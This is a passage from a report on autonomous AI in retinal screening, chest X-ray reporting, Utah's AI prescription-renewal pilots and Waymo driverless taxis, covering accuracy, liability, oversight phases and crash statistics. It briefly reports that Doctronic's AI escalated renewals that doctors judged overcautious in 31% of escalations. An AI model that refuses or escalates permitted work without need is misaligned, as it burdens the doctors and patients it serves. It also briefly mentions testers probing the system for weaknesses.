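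Measured accuracy still depends on the grading standard and the equipment. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, another 2026 review, notes that the sensitivity of IDx-DR in a Dutch study ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the standard used. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another study, which the company ran at eight clinics when it paired a new version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye. The old trial could not show how well the software would read a narrower picture with less contrast.

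### A narrow question and a liable developer

Retinal screening is well suited to full automation because the software has only one task, and researchers can check its results with better equipment. A specialist can examine any patient whose images the software can't assess. A needless referral leads to an appointment that American guidelines recommend once a year anyway.

The narrow question can also leave other eye diseases undetected. A specialist checking for retinopathy may notice glaucoma, but IDx-DR does not look for it. In the trial it cleared six patients with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two had the disease. It also cleared 13 patients with other changes in the retina, some of which may have been early macular degeneration. The FDA therefore warns people with diabetes to see an eye specialist about glaucoma even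 after a clear result.

If no doctor reads the photographs, an injured patient needs somebody else to hold responsible. Abràmoff argues that a company whose software does a specialist's job has to assume liability for it, Robeznieks reports in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, published by his company, now called Digital Diagnostics, Abràmoff says it has been "practicing for years" what he recommends. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary that sets out the company's position, describes this as liability for "the performance of the AI". Malpractice insurance also covers the system, according to *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* (2019).

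None of these accounts gives the wording of a customer contract, the amount of insurance or any cap on what the company would pay, though such terms could matter a great deal. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, says that developers may negotiate a limit on their total liability. They may also require a hospital to compensate them when its own staff cause the harm, perhaps by taking bad photographs.

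It is also unclear what would count as a failure. A contract may promise that the software will perform as the FDA authorised it, but the trial behind that authorisation missed about 13% of patients with the disease. One missed patient therefore doesn't show that the company broke its promise, and the patient might have to prove negligence, such as poor testing. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) analyses 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and calls the case law sparse. Accepting liability gives the company a reason to prevent errors, but the strength of that reason depends on the terms.

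The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants developers of autonomous systems to insure themselves and to accept liability in their contracts for system failure or misdiagnosis. But its policy, reprinted in Tyroch's resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), also calls for a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions", defined as a physician who could provide the same service without AI. Many family doctors wouldn't qualify because they can't grade a retina, which is why their clinics use the software. The resolution goes further than existing policy and asks the AMA to draft laws against using AI as a substitute for doctors, partly in response to a Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions.

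### Dark rooms and long journeys in Thailand

Thailand has had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so automated screening could help many people there. Google's retinal software had scored above 90% for both sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to see how the software worked in practice.

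Before the software arrived, nurses assessed the photographs and sent them to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could assess an image. The software could return a result in minutes, but only if it accepted the photograph. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. Uploading was also slow. When one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours, it screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

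Patients whose images were rejected were referred, even when the retina looked healthy to the nurse. For some patients this meant a long journey to a hospital and a day without pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they thought the journey would be an unnecessary hardship.

Suppose that 100 people have the disease and the software rejects the photographs of 21. If it finds 90% of cases among the other 79, it flags 71 people. Adding the 21 whose photographs were rejected, 92 get a referral. If half of them go, roughly the proportion in Rwanda, 46 reach a specialist. A more accurate algorithm would get at most four more people there, while better lighting, eye drops or a nearer specialist could help many more.

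In the American trial, too, first attempts often failed, and 35% of patients needed at least one more. Retries and eye drops reduced the share of patients without a result to 4%. The Thai figure counts images rather than patients, so the two are not directly comparable. Even so, the American result depended on what staff did after the first photograph failed as well as on the algorithm.

Referral is also a worse fallback in rural Thailand. The FDA could treat a needless referral as a minor harm because it assumed that the patient should see a specialist every year anyway. Under the earlier rule for escalation, a referral is a much greater burden when the specialist is a day's travel away.

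A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, gives a better picture of the algorithm itself. Among 7,651 patients, it classified sight-threatening disease correctly 94.7% of the time. It found 91.4% of the cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who reread every image as a safety measure. The software could therefore stay accurate outside the laboratory, but because specialists checked its decisions, the study did not test full delegation. The screening also led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, including those with poor eyesight or unreadable images, who all still had to travel.

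### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, automates part of a broader medical decision. It checks adults' chest X-rays for 75 kinds of abnormality. If it rules them all out with high confidence, it writes the report and signs it off, as Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains. All other X-rays go to a radiologist, so ChestLink never makes a final diagnosis of disease. Similarly, New Zealand's injury insurer designed its software never to refuse a claim.

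Oxipit (2022) reported that, on 10,000 X-rays taken in Finnish primary care, its ChestLink software passed 99.8% of the abnormal ones to a radiologist and signed off 36.4% of the normal ones, without missing any critical finding. If 7,000 of the X-rays were normal, ChestLink would sign off about 2,550 of them, plus 6 abnormal ones by mistake. Radiologists would have about a quarter fewer X-rays to read, and about 1 in 400 of the automatic reports would be wrong.

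The result looks different in a hospital with sicker patients. A Danish study of 1,529 patients, described in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, found that ChestLink could sign off 28% of the 429 normal X-rays. That is about 120 X-rays, or 8% of the total. ChestLink also signed off 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, so about 1 in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, although the researchers found no major mistake. The radiologists' original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, but doctors sometimes leave out minor abnormalities on purpose.

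A British evaluation covered far more X-rays but used a weaker reference standard, past decisions by staff. It compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 existing reports, which another program had sorted into normal and abnormal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

ChestLink received its European safety certification, a Class IIb CE mark, in 2022, and the Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra's product page lists the CE mark but no American clearance. The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports that radiologists have resisted this kind of automation. Two American radiology organisations told the FDA in 2020 that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous imaging software without more rigorous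 testing and monitoring.

Radiologists have a financial interest in the outcome, but their objection is stronger for chest X-rays than for retinal screening. Checking an X-ray for any abnormality is much harder than checking for one disease. The Danish study judged ChestLink against specialists who reread the same X-rays, so it would not have counted a missed tumour as an error if the tumour was too faint for anyone to see. The eye trial avoided much of this problem by checking IDx-DR against different pictures and a scan. A patient whose X-ray is wrongly cleared may also have no further X-ray planned, whereas all patients cleared by IDx-DR are told to come back in a year.

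Routine check-ups of mostly healthy people are the most promising use. One clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit recommends a gradual start. A hospital first runs the software on old X-rays, then has staff monitor its reports on new ones, and finally lets it sign off reports alone. Even then, the hospital has to keep sending radiologists a random sample of the cleared X-rays, as with the mole photographs that led to no referral.

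## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic could renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first such programme that any American state has approved. The approach is similar to that of Oxipit, which advises hospitals to let its X-ray software work alone only after staff have monitored it for a time. Under Utah's plan, doctors first check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then check renewals only afterwards, and finally check a small sample. Seven months after the launch they were still checking every renewal beforehand, so the published results describe a supervised system.

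### What Utah waived

A renewal lets a patient continue a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. Authorising one normally requires a licence, which software can't hold. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive such rules. The office's terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, but either party can end it at any time.

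Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't act against Doctronic's software for practising without a licence. It won't discipline a clinician whose name appears on a renewal either, as long as the clinician did nothing else and had no direct contact with the patient. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records that patients can obtain. Federal law and all privacy law still apply, and patients can still sue Doctronic.

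Once doctors stop checking every case, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw it, and the state has promised not to discipline that doctor. This is the reverse of the "liability sponge" described earlier, and it leaves the company as the main party to hold responsible.

The agreement lists 192 medicines, including statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, and Doctronic also left out injections. The AI cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. But the original list included some drugs that can do serious harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

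### From pill bottle to pharmacy

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, an electronic network that holds dispensing records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a doctor.
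4. It asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and whether they have side effects, allergies or new health problems. It also asks about other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal looks appropriate, it sends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. Otherwise a doctor licensed in Utah decides.

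The software also escalates cases when the information conflicts or the symptoms suggest the medicine is causing problems. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

The fallback is weaker when the software can't identify the patient or read the label. It then gives the patient an email address for technical support. Someone with two days of tablets left would have to arrange a renewal elsewhere.

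### Removing the doctor in stages

In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Full delegation begins in phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, because the software issues the renewals and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts disagree about which prescriptions doctors check. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that they check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, not the first 250 patients overall. The drug list has nine classes, including one for blood thinners and similar drugs. If only 10 of the first 250 patients take a drug in that class, ten cases without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of about 26%. Counting by class would be much safer because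 it would give 250 cases for those drugs alone.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. Officials have since written that the system must first demonstrate "consistent safety", but they did not give a number either.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors judged 31% of these escalations overcautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

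| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated | Overcautious | 87 |

The state's AI office welcomed the overcaution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. That seems right, since an unnecessary escalation takes some of a doctor's time, while a wrong renewal could put someone in hospital.

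Every case came from phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If phase one covers 250 patients, there were probably a few hundred cases at most, though some patients renewed several medicines. The 95% confidence interval for 91% agreement would be roughly 84% to 95% with 100 recommendations, but 89% to 93% with 1,000.

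Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, and neither the company nor the state appears to have announced a move to phase two since. This means either that fewer than 250 patients had used the service or that the state was requiring more review than the agreement's minimum. Fierce Healthcare also describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be far weaker than the agreement's review of every renewal.

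The data also include a higher figure, 97%, for the share of the AI's recommendations in which at least one doctor found renewal appropriate. A second doctor reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the score. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 agreed renewals and questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in dispute. The two doctors disagreed in most of the disputed cases, which also shows how much the AI's score depends on who reviews it.

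All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in disagreements between the AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. These results are reassuring about the AI and a doctor working together, but less so about the AI alone, because a doctor could stop any bad renewal before the patient took a tablet. An outside team also found possible weaknesses when testers tried to mislead the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

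Before the launch, Doctronic had relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of human clinicians in 99.2% of cases but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the company's founders co-wrote the study and that it had not been peer-reviewed. The study tested the AI on new complaints, so the pilot's 91%, though lower, is more relevant to renewals.

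### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request may be how a doctor learns that a condition is getting worse.

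These are broken-leg cases of the kind described earlier. One doctor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. The AI asks about such changes, perhaps more consistently than a hurried doctor would. But it can escalate a case based only on what the patient tells it or what the prescription record contains, and a patient may not know that their kidneys are failing.

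A day later, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine the data as it came in, and officials have since set up a joint working group with the board. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) repeated the call for suspension.

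The state had a good reason not to stop phase one, since patients had at least as much protection as in an ordinary online renewal. But its reply doesn't answer the board's objection to phases two and three, when patients would lose that protection.

### Deciding without the medical record

A record of dispensed medicines shows what a patient collected from the pharmacy, but not blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record before renewing any prescription.

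The office pointed out that other prescribers often work without the full record. Telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can give a 30-day emergency supply from their own dispensing records. The office conceded that these comparisons have limits, because a pharmacist may remember the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The pilot covers long-term treatment, where changes over time matter most.

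The memorandum lists three options. The strictest would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one of these, and to record the reason if the patient declined both. The third would change nothing. The office chose the second, partly because the strictest option might exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah.

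Patients without a regular doctor could still have taken the free appointment, which weakens that argument. The office also argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. But in the same memorandum, it notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and asks for laboratory results on file for the blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

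Its specific proposals for risky drugs are more convincing because they reduce the harm the AI can do even when it makes poor decisions. The office wanted flecainide off the list, and the state has since removed it. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would start with a 30-day supply, have to see a doctor at about day 90, and be reviewed twice a year after that.

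### Who is liable, and for what system

When the pilot began, Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance that covered the AI and would hold it to the same legal standards as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). But in May the state's AI office found a clause in the company's terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Because a renewal costs $4, few patients could have claimed more than $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot.

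Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, had already criticised the contract in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary as unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injured patients, TechTarget reports. A Stanford summary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), still describes the pilot as a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

Mello's other worry was "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after an organisation has adopted it, with less scrutiny than the first version received. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz has told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. His co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable medicines later. Adding a drug requires the state's written approval, but the agreement allows continuous updates to the AI and doesn't require the company to repeat the 250-patient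 review after a change. Doctors might therefore approve a cautious version in phase one, and patients might later use a more permissive one that no doctor had checked in advance.

The FDA authorised the retinal software but has taken no position on this pilot. It told reporters the matter was outside its remit. In a *Health Affairs* article cited by TechTarget, the physician Eric Bressman argues for a licensing system for clinical AI, with common standards for when an AI is ready for clinical use.

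### Acne creams and more renewals

On 5 October 2026 Utah let an AI write first prescriptions as well as renewals. Nolla Health's app covers eight topical acne medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Adults photograph their faces and answer health questions. The software scores the severity of the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the agreement excludes severe acne, oral medicines, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems.

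The state also approved a system from August AI that renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. An earlier pilot with Legion Health also uses AI to renew prescriptions. It sets minimum rates of agreement with doctors, which the Utah Department of Commerce has published, and requires the AI to escalate any patient who shows signs of mania or suicidal thoughts.

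| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with doctors required | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

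Doctronic's agreement rate of 91% would fail both of Legion's thresholds, as would the 97% rate that counts the second doctor's opinion. Since both rates come from the same cases, an agreement threshold means little unless the state also specifies how to count agreement. Small samples add to the problem, because a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still score above 98% on 250 requests about 13% of the time.

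Nolla says it agreed with doctors in more than 96% of its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The stronger argument for its pilot is that little can go wrong. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see for themselves. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the app checks on patients every week and that a doctor takes over if the treatment isn't working.

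Utah also seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* (2026) describes partnerships with outside evaluators. But Nolla is already considering adding birth control, which carries greater risks than a cream.

### Small samples and agreement rates

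If doctors find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The limit falls to 1.2% after 250 cases without a serious error, which is the length of Doctronic's first phase, and to 0.6% after 500, when Nolla moves to monthly samples. If Doctronic completed its first two phases without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. A health service might accept that rate if the errors caused peeling skin, but not if they caused internal bleeding.

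Sampling finds rare errors slowly. If a system issues 1,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, a reviewer who checks 10% of them will come across such an error about once every ten months. By then about ten patients will have received a bad renewal, and the reviewer still has to recognise the error. At 5%, the lower limit in Doctronic's agreement, the average wait is twenty months.

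The calculation also assumes that serious errors can be detected, but agreement with a doctor is a poor way to detect them. Doctronic's reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so missing information could lead both to the same error. If a patient forgets to mention black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, the AI and the doctor may both approve another month of blood thinners. The case then counts as agreement even if the patient is in hospital a week later. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated judgments, may raise the agreement rate further.

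The agreement rate can also understate the AI's accuracy. According to the state's memorandum, doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals with little individual review. If the AI detected a drug interaction that such a doctor had missed, its correct decision would lower the rate. The rate also counts a disagreement over a vitamin tablet the same as one over a blood thinner, although the expected losses are very different.

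Patient outcomes would also show whether the service does any good. The AI office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. If easier renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, Doctronic's AI could make more mistakes than a careful doctor and still leave patients better off. The state could test this by randomly assigning patients to AI renewals or the usual service, then comparing missed doses, hospital admissions and deaths. Random assignment matters because people who choose an AI service may be healthier or more organised than those who don't.

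So far the office has no robust evidence of benefits, because it scheduled most outcome measures for the later phases. Doctronic must report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but a patient who bleeds may go to a hospital that doesn't know to tell the company. The state could follow phase-one patients through hospital and pharmacy records now, while a doctor still approves each renewal.

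## Driverless taxis

Driving errors are easier to count than bad prescriptions because crashes leave damage that police, insurers and the operator can record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Those miles are enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but too few to settle whether they are involved in fewer deaths. Crash figures also leave out some serious failures, such as driving past a stopped school bus when no child is in the way.

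### What the passenger hands over

The passenger chooses a destination and the car makes the driving decisions, such as when to brake and whether a gap in traffic is big enough, without anyone approving them first. Waymo limits its cars to streets it has mapped and to certain types of road and weather. Its safety comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and doesn't cover driving in snow, because none of the cities in the data gets much snow.

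When the car encounters something it can't interpret, such as a street half blocked by a fallen tree, it can contact a remote assistant. The assistant looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. In ordinary service the assistant doesn't steer or brake, and the software can reject the suggestion. Unlike the escalation in earlier cases, the assistant provides information but the software still makes the decision. Remote assistance doesn't help in emergencies, such as when a child runs into the road, because there is no time to contact anyone.

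If the car can't continue, it has to stop safely, preferably by pulling over. Sometimes it stops in its lane, which usually protects the passenger but can endanger other people. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Events like this rarely appear in the federal crash data because they don't involve a collision.

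### When the driver is the fallback

Engineers sort automated cars into levels defined by the standards body SAE International. The levels relevant to driverless taxis differ mainly in who or what has to act when the system can't handle a situation.

| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the system can't cope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver has to notice and take over at once |
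| 3 | The system, in stated conditions | The driver takes over when asked |
| 4 | The system, in stated conditions | The system stops the car safely |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system stops the car safely |

Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Drivers can buy Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, but Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars don't exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

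A Level 2 driver has to watch a machine that rarely fails, a job Bainbridge thought people do badly. Level 3 lets the driver look away, but still relies on them as the fallback. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 270 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to put down a phone and work out what is happening. Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence of the safety of a car that relies on its owner to take over, even if the two cars drive equally well until then.

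### How Waymo compares itself with people

Waymo publishes its own comparison for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
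| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from roughly 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, it is narrower, about 79% to 85%. Both intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the benchmark.

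Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage for the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use. It gives more weight to the districts where it drives most, because busy central streets have more crashes than suburbs. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction to about 74%, which is still large.

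Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for differences in time of day because the official mileage is an annual average.

The improvement is larger for some types of crash than for others. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes they had 88, against an expected 169. Many of those 88 were probably the other driver's fault. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which compared types of crash across all American operators, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the car in front, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

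### An outside check and a disputed benchmark

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, is the IIHS's own comparison of driverless taxis with human drivers. Until June 2025, operators had to report even trivial contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, while people often don't report a dented bumper. Waymo deals with this difference by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. Teoh and colleagues instead read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

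Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Estimates for less common types of crash were less certain. Counting all crashes involving cyclists, regardless of who hit whom, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. But there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from well under half to nearly four times the human rate.

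The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, because Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6 without it. The IIHS averaged a whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the streets its taxis use. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it relies more on a model. Waymo's cars have about 90% fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark and 76% fewer than the IIHS benchmark.

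The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but its data are not wholly independent because Waymo supplied the mileage and operators wrote the crash descriptions.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because in 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was in the Waymo to be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure somebody. Waymo answers that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell just as much. This supports the claim that its cars have fewer serious crashes, but it doesn't separate trips with a passenger from empty ones. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles are empty. If half of the miles in the IIHS study were empty, the 33 crashes with somebody aboard would come to 1.32 per million miles with a passenger. That is about 67% below the human rate, almost the same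 reduction as for all miles.

### Newer cars and better drivers

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims allow a partial test of this objection, because insurers know the age of the cars they cover.

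The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo had no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of cars built between 2018 and 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. The injury figures call for caution because Waymo had only two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

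Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test. Waymo has compared its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of such drivers, but it has no crash rate for them because the available data don't show how many miles they drive. A city deciding whether to allow the service needs to estimate what happens if a Waymo replaces a typical journey, and the average is the right comparison for that, though Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

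### What the miles show about deaths

Fatal crashes are rare even when people drive. The United States had 1.13 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2018 and about 1.34 in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate, 271 million miles of driving would result in between three and four deaths.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the consequences in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is below that rate takes

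$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate, as opposed to putting a limit on it, takes far longer. After $k$ deaths the margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. If the fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

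Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before launch. Waymo has since launched and driven nearly 275 million miles, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle struck him. Neither crash suggests that Waymo drove badly, but a fair comparison with human drivers has to include both because the human figures also count every vehicle involved.

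The IIHS data give a closer benchmark than the national death rate. Human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, that rate would produce about six. Even if the two known crashes were the only ones, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's expected number would be 6.3, so the record suggests a lower rate than that of human drivers but doesn't quite rule out the human rate. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate figure on deaths.

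Waymo added 50 million miles to its total between March and June 2026. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion would take 44 years. The cars and software will have changed many times by then, so the total would combine the records of many different versions. A clear difference from human drivers would show up much sooner.

### One rule in three thousand cars

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving round a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar cases. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody was hurt, so these incidents did not affect the crash rate.

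The cars had detected the school buses, but Waymo had designed its software not to obstruct priority vehicles, which included school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes recall documents explaining that, after a car stopped, the software could determine that it was in the bus's way and make it drive on. More than 3,000 Waymos had this fault, whereas a human driver's misunderstanding of the law on school buses affects only how that person drives.

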